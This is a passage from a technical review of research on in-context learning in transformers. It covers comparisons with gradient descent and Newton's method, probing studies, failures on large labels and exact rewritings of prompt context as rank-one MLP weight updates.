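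The ceiling matters most for models that output a number directly. A language model also normalises before its readout, but its readout scores possible next tokens, so the model can write a number of any size as a sequence of tokens.

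## What experiments and probes find in trained transformers with all their parts

Researchers have also trained complete transformers from scratch on regression and related tasks, then searched the trained models for known algorithms. Many of these models follow the GPT-2-style design of Garg and colleagues, with 12 layers and eight heads. On prompts like those in training, their predictions closely match those of the best regression methods, and their hidden states contain several quantities those methods compute. Their predictions also improve much faster per layer than plain gradient descent's would per step. But when the labels are larger than in training, the models make errors that gradient descent, Newton's method and least squares would avoid.

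### Models whose losses match a gradient-based algorithm

The 12-block model of von Oswald and colleagues, which came close to GD++, had MLPs and several heads, but it used linear attention and had no LayerNorm, so it was not a complete transformer.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tested standard seven-layer models with softmax, MLPs and LayerNorm. A mesa-optimizer is an optimiser that training creates inside a network. The task was closer to language modelling than regression is. Each sequence consisted of vectors $s_1,s_2,\dots$, and the model had to predict the next vector at every position. In the simplest version, each vector depends linearly on the one before, through a matrix that changes from sequence to sequence.

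A good predictor has to estimate that matrix from the sequence so far. This is a regression problem in which each vector is an input and the next vector is its label. With a small penalty $\epsilon$ on large weights, the least-squares prediction is

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\Bigl(\sum_{i<t}s_{i+1}s_i^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i<t}s_is_i^\top+\epsilon I\Bigr)^{-1}s_t .$$

Stacking ordinary gradient steps works poorly here because each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the positions update their labels using different amounts of data. The paper therefore proposes a construction in which most layers multiply $s_t$ by better and better approximations to the inverse matrix, and a single gradient step follows. Like GD++, the construction makes the problem easier by changing the inputs.

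At every context length, trained models with three and seven layers had almost exactly the same loss as three and seven steps of this algorithm, respectively. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's constants for the lowest loss, not for agreement with the models, so the match is less likely to be an artefact of fitting. The match also held for nonlinear sequences, as long as the algorithm received the true nonlinear features, and for sequences that revealed only part of the system's state, as long as the algorithm received several past observations at once.

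Two algorithms can have the same average loss and still work differently, so von Oswald and colleagues also altered the trained models. They replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first barely changed the loss, but replacing the first raised it much more. The first layer attended to the current and previous positions regardless of their content, which it needs to do to put each input and its label into one token.

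This result counts against another explanation of in-context learning, the induction head. An induction head finds the earlier vectors most similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. Doing this well requires sharply peaked attention weights, which linear attention cannot produce. An induction head's predictions also become much less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, even if the context grows in proportion, whereas least squares is hardly affected.

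As further support for its theory, the paper introduces a new attention layer that solves the penalised least-squares problem exactly. A model with one softmax layer followed by one of these layers outperformed the seven-layer transformer. This is good evidence that least squares suits the task, but weaker evidence that the ordinary transformer uses it.

### What matching predictions can establish

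Akyürek and colleagues compared a trained transformer with several textbook methods, including nearest neighbours, one gradient step, ridge regression and least squares. Their main model had 16 layers, four heads and 512 numbers per token, and they trained it on prompts of 40 examples. They measured the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and each method's. They also fitted a linear function to the transformer's predictions on many queries to find the weight vector those predictions imply.

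With eight-dimensional inputs and no noise, the model agreed closely with least squares for almost any number of examples. The squared difference between them, scaled for dimension, was below 0.01, and the other methods were clearly further from the model. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. If the only example is $x=(1,1)$ with label 2, for instance, the weights $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ all fit. Least squares conventionally takes the shortest of these vectors, $(1,1)$, and the model's predictions were consistent with this choice.

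When the labels were noisy, the model behaved like ridge regression. The penalty that best matched the model's behaviour was always the Bayes-optimal one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the task weights.

These results are weaker evidence about the algorithm than they seem. Training minimises average squared error, and any network close to the Bayes optimum must make nearly the same predictions, however it computes them. The preference for the shortest weight vector also does not distinguish between gradient descent from zero, GD++ and Newton's method, because all three build their weights from combinations of the context inputs and so approach the shortest solution.

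Smaller models are more informative because they cannot reach the optimum. On noiseless data, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was loose. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe these as distinct phases, but one iterative algorithm could produce all of them. Stopping gradient descent early shrinks the weights most along the directions in which the inputs vary least, much as ridge regression does.

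Their experiments with width also count against one of their own constructions as an account of how trained models work. The construction performs ridge regression on $d$-dimensional inputs by storing a matrix with $d^2$ entries in each token, which is 64 numbers for eight-dimensional inputs and 256 for sixteen-dimensional ones. Trained models came close to ridge regression with only 16 and 32 numbers per token, respectively, so they must have computed it differently.

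The main model's match with least squares was also not exact. When the context had fewer examples than dimensions, the model's predictions were not quite linear in the query, whereas those of gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares are exactly linear. The model's predictions became more linear as examples were added.

### Progress from layer to layer

Comparing intermediate layers gives more information than comparing final predictions, because algorithms that reach the same answer can approach it at different speeds. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* compares the layers of a standard 12-layer, eight-head model, given 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples, with steps of Newton's method and gradient descent. The researchers froze the model and trained a new linear readout for each layer to turn its hidden states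 into predictions. For each layer, they then looked for the number of Newton iterations, or gradient steps, whose pattern of errors across the prompt was most similar to the layer's own.

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations. The last few layers matched about 21 iterations, when both the model and Newton's method had practically reached the least-squares answer. The equivalent number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Each Newton iteration roughly doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, so three iterations per layer multiply it by about eight.

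A harder version of the task had inputs with variance 100 in half of the directions and variance 1 in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations. Because the directions were random in every prompt, this result rules out gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner, like the one optimal for a single linear layer.

In the same comparison, an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input in order, learned the task less well and did not behave like Newton's method. Its error was similar to that of about five Newton iterations, but it was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones. Five iterations of Newton's method treat all examples alike, whereas gradient descent that takes one example at a time also favours recent ones.

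Besides Newton's method and GD++, BFGS also fits these results. It builds up an estimate of the curvature from successive gradients, and it too advanced at a steady rate per layer. The paper therefore claims only that transformers approximate some second-order method.

The paper's own construction of Newton's method does not describe the trained model. It needs $k+8$ layers for $k$ iterations, so 12 layers would allow only four iterations instead of 21. The trained readouts also complicate the comparison, because they may compute part of the prediction themselves and so give a better one than any the network has formed at that layer.

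### Quantities that probes can read

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's hidden states. In a transformer trained on four-dimensional regression, Akyürek and colleagues probed for the moment vector $\sum_i y_ix_i$, which is proportional to the first gradient step from zero, and for the least-squares weight vector. They trained a separate probe for each quantity, layer and number of examples, and each probe learned which positions to use.

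The probes recovered the moment vector from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12, which is the order in which an algorithm would compute them. A probe with a hidden layer did better than a linear one, so the model stores both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the hand-written constructions.

As a control, Akyürek and colleagues probed a second transformer, trained on prompts whose weights were always $(1,1,1,1)$. This model could predict every label by adding up the query's coordinates, without learning anything from the context. The probes did much worse on it, especially for the moment vector. The main model therefore encoded this information because it was trained on a task that requires in-context learning. But the control does not show which algorithm the main model used, because gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all need the moment vector.

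Finding the weights in a late layer is also less surprising than it sounds. If a model accurately predicts $w^\top x_q$ for every query, someone could recover $w$ by giving it one query per coordinate and reading off the predictions. Those predictions depend on the context only through the hidden states of the context tokens, so together these states must determine $w$. A powerful enough probe could also compute $w$ from the raw examples, so a probe measures how easy $w$ is to extract at each layer.

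In the seven-layer autoregressive softmax transformers, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear probes to recover both the next vector and the product of the current vector and the inverse matrix in the least-squares formula. Both became easier to decode in deeper layers and with longer contexts. The second quantity is more specific to their proposed algorithm, because a model can predict well without computing it. As with the earlier results, though, a network can contain a quantity without using it. Residual connections carry old information forward, so a context label may remain readable long after the last layer that uses it.

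### Lower layers compute features and upper layers fit them

In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task that should require two separate stages. A fixed random neural network $\Phi$ turned each 20-dimensional input into features, and each prompt had its own weights $w$. The labels were $y=w^\top\Phi(x)$ plus noise. The best strategy is to compute $\Phi(x)$ for every input and then run ridge regression on these features. The transformers had 12 layers, eight heads and 256 numbers per token, and their losses were close to the Bayes optimum.

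Linear probes decoded the features from the input tokens most accurately at a layer between 1 and 5, and this layer came later when $\Phi$ had more layers. The features were harder to decode in the upper layers, whereas the best ridge prediction became steadily easier to decode through the layers. In the clearest case, where $\Phi$ had four layers, the model computed the features by layer 5, copied them to the label tokens at layer 6 and improved its predictions from layer 7 onwards. The copies were less accurate than the originals.

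The same division appeared when each vector in a sequence depended on the previous three through a fixed network. The model first gathered the preceding inputs into the current token, one at layer 3 and another at layer 4. After computing the features, it copied them only to the next token, where they could be paired with their label. Probes found no sign of older features at that token. Such selective copying would be unexpected in a model that simply mixed all its tokens together.

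When each prompt could use any one of several feature networks, the models' losses were somewhat further from the optimum. In some settings, the probes suggested that the model performed regression with each set of features and then chose between the results, but in others they did not.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the upper layers could do regression without the lower ones. They took a model trained with a three-layer $\Phi$, removed its first four layers and froze the rest. They gave the remaining layers ordinary linear regression problems in 20 dimensions through a newly trained embedding layer, which was needed because these layers had previously received only the output of the lower ones.

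When the embedding was a one-layer transformer, the upper layers solved the problems almost optimally. A one-layer transformer on its own did no better than a trivial predictor, so the frozen upper layers must have done most of the regression. Linear embeddings gave moderate results. One that placed each input in its label's token did slightly better than one that did not, as expected if the upper layers need inputs and labels together.

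The experiment is stronger evidence than a probe because the frozen layers had to produce correct predictions, not just contain information. It does not identify the algorithm those layers use. It also does not prove that they do the same thing in the original model, because the new embedding could learn to present the data in whatever form the frozen layers can use. A more direct test would change the decoded features or weights inside the original network and check whether its predictions changed as regression requires. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such causal interventions could be more convincing than probes.

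### Why unfamiliar prompts separate algorithms

Suppose a one-dimensional regression model trains on contexts whose inputs have a mean square of 1. Five gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.9 leave $0.1^5$ of the initial error in the slope. Three Newton iterations from a fixed starting estimate of 0.9 leave $0.1^8$ of it. For practical purposes, both give the same answer as least squares.

Doubling every input raises the mean square to 4, so each gradient step multiplies the error by $1-0.9\times4=-2.6$. After five steps, gradient descent gives about 120 times the correct slope. Newton's iteration gives about $-2{,}087$ times the correct slope, and least squares is still exact. Newton's iteration stays stable if its starting estimate shrinks as the inputs grow, but a transformer would have to compute that estimate from each prompt.

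Scaling the labels is another way to test whether a model runs one of these algorithms. They are all linear in the labels, as are GD++ and ridge regression with a fixed penalty. If every label becomes ten times larger and the inputs stay the same, their predictions also become ten times larger and their squared errors grow by a factor of 100. A model that clearly breaks this rule cannot be carrying out any of them exactly, even if its predictions match theirs closely on familiar prompts.

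A model's particular mistakes can also support a proposed mechanism. Von Oswald and colleagues gave ordinary regression prompts to the models they had trained only to predict sequences. In the prompt $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2$, pairing every token with the next one gives the correct pairs $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ and the false pair $(y_1,x_2)$. A prompt with $n$ examples gives $n-1$ false pairs.

The models' error rose at first, then fell as they saw more examples. Least squares on the same overlapping pairs had a similar error curve, including the initial rise. The proposed mechanism therefore accounts for a mistake that the researchers had not trained into the models. Large language models sometimes show the same pattern, and false pairs may be one of the causes.

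### Precision and large labels

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested how accurate transformers become when exact solutions are possible. Their problems had 20 noiseless examples and five unknown weights. At first, adding layers lowered the error faster than adding gradient steps did, much as in the comparison with Newton's method. But with 64 layers the error was still about $10^{-8}$, little better than with 32, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

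Part of the cause seems to be multiplication, which both gradient descent and Newton's method depend on. On separate test tasks, two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and to apply linear maps with errors of about $10^{-8}$, but an eight-layer model learning to multiply pairs of numbers reached only $10^{-6}$. Liu and colleagues also proved that a single layer of softmax attention with one head cannot square its inputs exactly.

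But the training procedure also limits precision. Liu and colleagues trained linear attention and a gated convolutional network, both of which can multiply exactly, to reproduce a gradient step. Standard training stopped at an error of around $10^{-5}$. After they reduced the noise in the training gradients, three-layer models learned the step well enough to reach an error of about $10^{-13}$ when applied repeatedly. These models were trained on the result of a gradient step, whereas the transformers had to find a method from the problems and answers alone. A transformer whose error stops falling at $10^{-8}$ could therefore still be carrying out gradient-like steps imprecisely.

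Their test with larger labels is harder to reconcile with a standard algorithm. They trained a 12-layer transformer on problems whose inputs had a controlled range of curvature. They then tested it on problems with the same input distribution but with weights, and therefore labels, about ten times as large. The squared error rose by a factor of about $10^8$, instead of the 100 expected if errors grew in proportion to the labels.

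Naim and colleagues found the same kind of failure on polynomials of degree one to six. When the coefficients of their straight lines came from a range ten times as wide as in training, the transformer's squared error rose by a factor of about three million instead of the expected 100. The error of kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel rose by close to the expected factor, from 0.000022 to 0.0023.

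Longer training, a wider training range and a gradual increase in difficulty changed the size of the errors but not the overall pattern. The failure also persisted when the labels in each prompt were divided by their own scale and the prediction was multiplied back afterwards. This is surprising because the rescaling should remove any uniform change in label size from the network's input. The pattern also appeared on a nonlinear task with ten-dimensional inputs, so it is not limited to one-dimensional curves.

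Naim and colleagues conclude that these models have not learned a regression procedure that works independently of the training distribution. That conclusion is well supported, but it does not rule out an approximate algorithm that works within the training range. The pair of softmax heads that approximates a gradient step is a simple example. With output scales of $\pm8$, it came close to the exact centred step for a query of 2 in the recurring two-point problem. For a query of 20, the exact step gives 40, but the two heads give only 8.0. The weights implement the same approximation in both cases, but the heads' outputs level off because softmax is close to linear only for small scores.

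This reply explains why a model could follow gradient descent on familiar inputs and fail on large ones, but it is less convincing for the failures with larger labels. The two softmax heads alone do not explain those failures, because their scores depend only on the inputs and their output is linear in the labels. MLPs and normalisation also act on the labels, so a complete transformer can lose this linearity even if it approximates a regression algorithm over the range of labels used in training.

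### Changing the attention inside a trained model

To explain the failures on large queries, Naim and colleagues measured the effective number of context positions that attention used, $1/\sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ are the attention weights. This number is 40 when attention spreads evenly over 40 positions and 1 when it falls entirely on one. In the first layer of the model trained on straight lines, the average fell to about 1.8 when queries came from a range nine times as wide as in training. Attention to fewer than two positions on average provides little information for estimating a line.

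They then tested whether this concentration caused the errors by dividing all the attention scores by a constant, which spreads the attention more evenly. This did not improve a trained model's predictions on unfamiliar prompts, and strong smoothing made them worse on large shifts. Because the trained weights might have been unsuited to the change, the researchers also trained new models with smoother attention from the start, but these still failed.

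Models without MLPs also failed, so the failure does not require MLPs. Models retrained with linear attention, which has no softmax to concentrate the weights, failed too. Concentrated attention may contribute to the errors of standard transformers, but these experiments do not support it as the only cause.

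## Rewriting context as a weight change in language models

Almost all the models discussed so far were trained from scratch on regression. A text prompt doesn't pose such a well-defined problem, so language models need different tests. Some researchers have compared the effect of a prompt with that of fine-tuning, which means training the model's weights further on the same examples. Others have calculated a change to the MLP weights that has exactly the same effect as the context. The comparisons give little support to the idea that language models perform gradient descent in the forward pass. The calculations are correct, but they hold for any network, including networks that can't learn from a prompt.

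### Attention as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, started from a fact about linear layers. When gradient descent trains such a layer on inputs $x'_1,x'_2,\dots$, it changes the weight matrix by a sum of outer products,

$$\Delta W=\sum_i e_i\,x_i'^\top ,$$

where $e_i$ is the error signal of example $i$, scaled by the learning rate. For a new input $x$, this change adds $\sum_i e_i\,(x_i'^\top x)$ to the output. That is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values.

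They then read the equation in the other direction. Let the columns of $X$ be the query's own tokens, and let $x'_i$ be the tokens of the examples in the prompt. Without softmax and the scaling factor, a head with query vector $q$ outputs

$$\Bigl(W_VX\,(W_KX)^\top+\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top\Bigr)\,q .$$

The head would apply only the first matrix in the brackets if the prompt contained no examples. The examples add the second matrix, which has the same form as $\Delta W$. Dai and colleagues call the vectors $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

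Softmax prevents the separation into an old matrix and an update, because it makes all the attention weights share one denominator. If the query consists of a single token, that token gets all the attention. Adding one example token with the same score cuts its share to half, so the example also changes the old matrix's term. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex than their relaxed version.

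The match with gradient descent is also incomplete in the linear case. In gradient descent, $e_i$ depends on the difference between a prediction and a label, and is zero when the prediction is right. The vector $W_Vx'_i$ is just a linear function of one token. It does equal an error signal with the hand-built weights of von Oswald and colleagues, but the rewriting works for any $W_K$ and $W_V$, so it is not evidence that a language model has weights of that kind.

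### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with two GPT models (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) on six text classification tasks, using up to 32 examples per prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned the key and value matrices on the same examples, taking one step per example in prompt order. They list the shared examples, the shared order and the restriction to keys and values among the similarities between in-context learning and fine-tuning, but all three result from how they set up the fine-tuning.

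The measured similarities are more informative. In the smaller model, prompting corrected 86% of the test questions that fine-tuning corrected, and in the larger model it corrected 89%. Part of this overlap reflects the overall accuracy of prompting. On the sentiment task SST2, for example, the smaller model with a prompt answered 92.7% of all questions correctly, and 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected.

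They also measured how prompting and fine-tuning changed the output of the attention layers. The cosine similarity between the two changes (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) averaged 0.19 and 0.23 for the two models, compared with about zero for random changes. Fine-tuning also made the attention scores on the query's tokens more similar to the prompted model's, raising the similarity from 0.34 to 0.44 in the smaller model.

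These similarities are modest, and so was the effect of fine-tuning. In the smaller model, average accuracy over the six tasks was 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with a prompt. This kind of fine-tuning therefore raised accuracy by less than half as much as the prompt did.

In a last experiment, Dai and colleagues added a decaying average of past value vectors to attention, by analogy with momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take the gain as further support for their account. But there is a simpler explanation, because the added term gives recent tokens more weight, and they cite earlier work in which such a bias helped language modelling.

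### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in how these measurements compared attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to unit length before calculating the changes. Suppose the original output $z$ has length 1, and $r$ and $r'$ are unrelated random vectors, each of squared length 3. Adding either one to $z$ gives a vector of length 2, so after scaling, the two changes are $(r-z)/2$ and $(r'-z)/2$. They share the component $-z/2$, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25, higher than the average similarity in either GPT model.

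Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Deutch and colleagues also replaced the measure for attention scores with one that compares the changes in the scores. The old measure compared the scores themselves, so it depended heavily on their earlier values.

They then ran the same tests on untrained models and on models that kept only their pretrained embeddings and normalisation layers. Neither kind can learn from a prompt, so any similarity must come from the architecture or the measure. The table gives averages over the five tasks on which they tested every variant. The last row uses a different fine-tuning method, which they designed to suit the forward pass.

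| Model and fine-tuning method | Change in attention output | Change in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, ordinary | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalisation pretrained, ordinary | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained, ordinary | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Pretrained, layer by layer | 0.17 | 0.32 |

For attention outputs, the pretrained model does no better than the untrained ones. For attention scores it does somewhat better on average, so Deutch and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that untrained models score at least as well. But because a random network reaches most of the pretrained model's score, this measure is poor evidence for a learned mechanism.

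The last row of the table comes from their second objection, which concerns the order of the layers. In a forward pass, the context can affect a layer only through the layers below it. Ordinary fine-tuning calculates the change to a layer from the error at the model's output, which depends on all the layers above. A layer can't apply that change during the same forward pass because the layers above it haven't run yet.

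To remove this mismatch, Deutch and colleagues used the model's own readout to turn each layer's output into a prediction of the next token, then updated each layer using only the error in that layer's prediction. The similarity rose on both measures but stayed low. They caution that the layer-by-layer method also made much larger updates, which might explain some of the increase.

The objection applies to the idea that each layer of a language model fine-tunes itself, but not to the construction by Panigrahi and colleagues, which has enough layers to run a smaller model forwards and then backwards. Deutch and colleagues also point out that "gradient descent" in the regression papers refers to updating a small implicit model, usually a linear one, whereas Dai and colleagues use it to refer to updating the transformer itself. Evidence that a transformer does the first does not show that it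 does the second.

### Tests on LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues compared the predictions of prompted and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B on four classification tasks, with one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where the regression experiments had suggested an implicit model might be. For each test question, they looked at the ten most probable next tokens.

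The prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompted models given the same examples in different orders. The gap was about the same for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With a single example, some version of fine-tuning came close to the prompt's accuracy on each task, but which version did so varied by task.

However, token overlap is a weak test. Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with one another, and most pairs that differed in learning rate and length of training had little overlap either. By this measure, two runs of gradient descent could count as different algorithms. The fine-tuning also worked badly. With up to 200 passes over the examples, accuracy on SST2 was only 49% with eight examples, and it reached 75% with 512. The experiments show that prompting doesn't resemble this kind of fine-tuning, but they don't show whether it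 resembles fine-tuning that works better.

Their other argument is that a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples in its prompt, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent is also sensitive to order if it takes one example at a time, as it did in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. Shen and colleagues tested such variants on ten orderings of eight news articles and found that prompting was still much more sensitive to order. But the sensitivity of fine-tuning fell as training went on, so it looks more stable after 200 passes than it would after one. The order of examples also affects stacked gradient steps if each token can attend only to earlier ones.

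### Learning a task or recognising it

Examples in a text prompt may also serve a different purpose from those in a regression prompt. In the regression experiments, only the examples can reveal the task. A language model given two French words with their translations may already be able to translate a third, and mainly need the examples to identify the task as translation. A small model trained only on regression can't show how much of in-context learning in language models is this kind of task recognition, however closely it follows gradient descent.

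Shen and colleagues suggest that recognition may explain why prompts with so few examples beat fine-tuning. Changing the labels in a prompt can test this, because wrong labels should lead a model to wrong answers if it is fitting the examples by gradient descent. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which random labels did not dramatically reduce accuracy, and a later one in which larger models started to learn from switched labels. So the balance between recognising a task and learning it seems to depend on model size.

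### An exact patch for the MLP

Dherin and colleagues also found a way to rewrite context as a weight change without approximating attention. Take the last token of a prompt, and let $f$ be the vector that its MLP receives when the token stands alone. With the context in front of it, attention changes this vector to $g$. The MLP first multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, so the context matters to it only because $Wg$ replaces $Wf$. The same thing happens if the input stays at $f$ and the matrix changes to $W+\Delta W$, provided that $(W+\Delta W)f=Wg$. One solution is

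$$\Delta W=\frac{W(g-f)\,f^\top}{\lVert f\rVert^2}.$$

We can check this by multiplying the matrix by $f$. Since $f^\top f=\lVert f\rVert^2$, the result is $W(g-f)$, exactly the difference that the context made. The matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

For a small example, let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad f=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

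With the context, the MLP computes $Wg=(1,4)$. The shift $g-f$ is $(-1,2)$, which $W$ turns into $(-1,1)$, and $\lVert f\rVert^2=5$. The patch and the new matrix are therefore

$$\Delta W=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.2\\1.4&1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $f$ gives $(1.2-0.2,\;2.8+1.2)=(1,4)$, as required.

Many other matrices also satisfy the equation, because it only constrains what happens to the single vector $f$. Adding any matrix that sends $f$ to zero to the patch gives another solution. Dherin and colleagues prove that their patch is the smallest solution, meaning that it has the lowest sum of squared entries. It doesn't change the output for any input perpendicular to $f$. In the example, the vector $(1,-2)$ gives $(1,-1)$ with or without the patch.

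In a block with residual connections, the change in the attention output also bypasses the MLP. A second patch corrects for this by adding the missing difference to the MLP's final bias. With several blocks, the patches are calculated from the bottom up, so that each block receives the correct input from the patched block below it before getting its own patch. Dherin and colleagues tested this on a ten-layer transformer with LayerNorm and eight heads, trained on linear regression. The outputs of the patched model without context and the original model with context agreed to about one part in a million.

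The derivation assumes nothing about attention except that it outputs a vector. Softmax and multiple heads, which complicated the exact match with gradient descent, therefore make no difference here. For the same reason, the result also holds for recurrent networks, prompts without examples, and networks with random weights.

### Every position and every modern block

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, noticed that the original treatment of residual connections did not quite match the usual design, in which LayerNorm comes before attention and the MLP. They therefore define $f$ and $g$ as the complete inputs to the MLP, after the residual connection and LayerNorm, which leaves the formula for $\Delta W$ unchanged. Normalisation distorts the hand-built gradient step, but the patch $\Delta W$ only has to reproduce whatever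 vector normalisation produces.

They also extended the result from the last token to every position in any block. Each position has its own $g$, but all positions share the same $f$, the input for the query alone. For a position other than the last, the patch therefore has to turn the query's token into a different token as well as add the effect of the context. The equations held in every block of a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

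Large language models differ from these blocks in two ways. Their MLPs are often gated, with two input matrices instead of one, and most have no biases to absorb $\delta$, the difference that the context makes to the residual stream. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) handled gating by patching both input matrices with the same formula. They also found another place to absorb $\delta$ in each common design.

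| Type of block | Parameter that changes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | Final bias | $\delta$ |
| Llama | Last matrix of the MLP, whose input is $y$ | $\delta y^\top/\lVert y\rVert^2$ |
| Gemma | Scale of the RMSNorm after the MLP, whose normalised output is $h$ | $\delta$ divided by $h$, entry by entry |
| Mixture of experts, such as Mixtral | Output parameters of each active expert | Enough to add $\delta/S$ to the expert's output |

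A mixture-of-experts block contains several MLPs and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. $S$ is the sum of the weights the router gives to the chosen MLPs. In some models, such as GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the context never reaches the MLP's input and only the residual difference needs a patch.

### Token agreement in Gemma 3 and Falcon

Goldwaser and colleagues tested the patches on Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google, and on Falcon-7B. They proved the results for Llama and for mixtures of experts but did not test them. In the main test, they prompted Gemma 3 to write a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. The original model received the prompt and all the text generated so far, while the patched model received only the current token. The researchers recalculated the patches for every new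 token. If the two models produced different next tokens, they recorded the mismatch and continued with the original model's token.

With 32-bit numbers, the two models always agreed. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, they agreed on 87.5% of the tokens. The errors came from the Gemma patch in the table, which divides by the entries of $h$. Some of these are close to zero, so dividing by them magnifies rounding errors. A more stable version makes most of the correction in the last matrix of the MLP and leaves only a small remainder for the scale. This raised agreement in bfloat16 to 100%. Falcon has no normalisation after the MLP, and its patched version matched every token in bfloat16 without the fix. The method also worked when the context included an image.

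In theory, patching the last layer alone would be enough. In practice this was numerically unreliable, but patching the last few layers worked well.

To calculate the patches, the researchers first ran the original model with its full context and recorded the output of every layer. Algebra guarantees that the patched model will fully agree with the original, up to rounding, so the experiment shows only that the arithmetic is stable enough to work in a real model. The result would have been the same even if the model learned from prompts in some entirely different way.

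### When no patch exists

The patches work only if the input $f$ is nonzero, and the Gemma version also requires every entry of $h$ to be nonzero. A more serious failure occurs if a block ends its MLP with RMSNorm and has no trainable scale.

Suppose such a block has four numbers per token. RMSNorm then gives every MLP output a length of 2. If the output with context is $(1,1,1,1)$ and the patch must also supply a residual difference of $(1,1,1,1)$, the MLP would have to output $(2,2,2,2)$. This vector has length 4, so no change to the weights before the normalisation can produce it. Goldwaser and colleagues prove the general case by showing that two outputs of RMSNorm can differ by at most twice their maximum length, while attention can change the residual stream by any amount. They add that no real architecture has this design.

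### Is the patch a gradient step?

If the context arrives one token at a time, the patch changes with each of them, and the MLP's first matrix moves through a sequence $W_0,W_1,\dots,W_n$. Dherin and colleagues write this sequence as gradient descent,

$$W_{i+1}=W_i-\frac{1}{\lVert f\rVert^2}\nabla L_i(W_i),\qquad L_i(W)=\mathrm{tr}(\Delta_i^\top W),\qquad \Delta_i=W_0\,(g_i-g_{i+1})\,f^\top,$$

where $g_i$ is the MLP's input after $i$ context tokens. The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries in $\Delta_i$ and $W$, so its gradient is $\Delta_i$.

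Each loss is defined by the update it is supposed to explain, so any sequence can be written as gradient descent in this way. Going from 3 to 7 to 2, for instance, takes two steps with a learning rate of 1, first on the loss $-4w$ and then on the loss $5w$. Neither loss has a minimum for the steps to approach. Dherin and colleagues concede that any sequence can be written this way. They argue that the content of their result is in the gradient, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output.

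With the right weights, the patch does become a real gradient step. They use linear attention on tokens $(x_i,y_i)$, with $-\eta x_i$ as keys and the whole tokens as values, and reduce the MLP to the single row $W=(w,-1)$. Take the two recurring examples, $x=1$ with label 2 and $x=0.5$ with label 1, and let $w=0$ and $\eta=0.8$. For a query of 2, the MLP's input is $f=(2,0)$ without the context and $g=(0,-4)$ with it, so the prediction is $Wg=4$, which is correct. The patch is

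$$\Delta W=\frac{4\cdot(2,0)}{4}=(2,0),$$

and the patched row is $(2,-1)$. Its first entry is the regression weight after one gradient step from zero. A query of 3 gives the same patch.

This is essentially the block that Zhang, Wu and Bartlett analysed, which takes one gradient step from a learned starting point. The gradient step comes from the choice of keys, values and readout. With other weights, the same formula would give an equally exact patch unrelated to least squares.

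The evidence for softmax attention comes from an experiment. Dherin and colleagues compared the patches of a one-layer transformer trained on two-dimensional regression with the updates from fine-tuning its MLP on the same examples. Both lowered the test error at a similar rate, and the directions of the two weight changes were closely aligned. The algebra does not guarantee either result. But the model had already learned to solve this task, so its output had to move towards the right answer, as it also does under fine-tuning. The comparison also lacks an untrained baseline, which mattered a lot in the tests of implicit fine-tuning.

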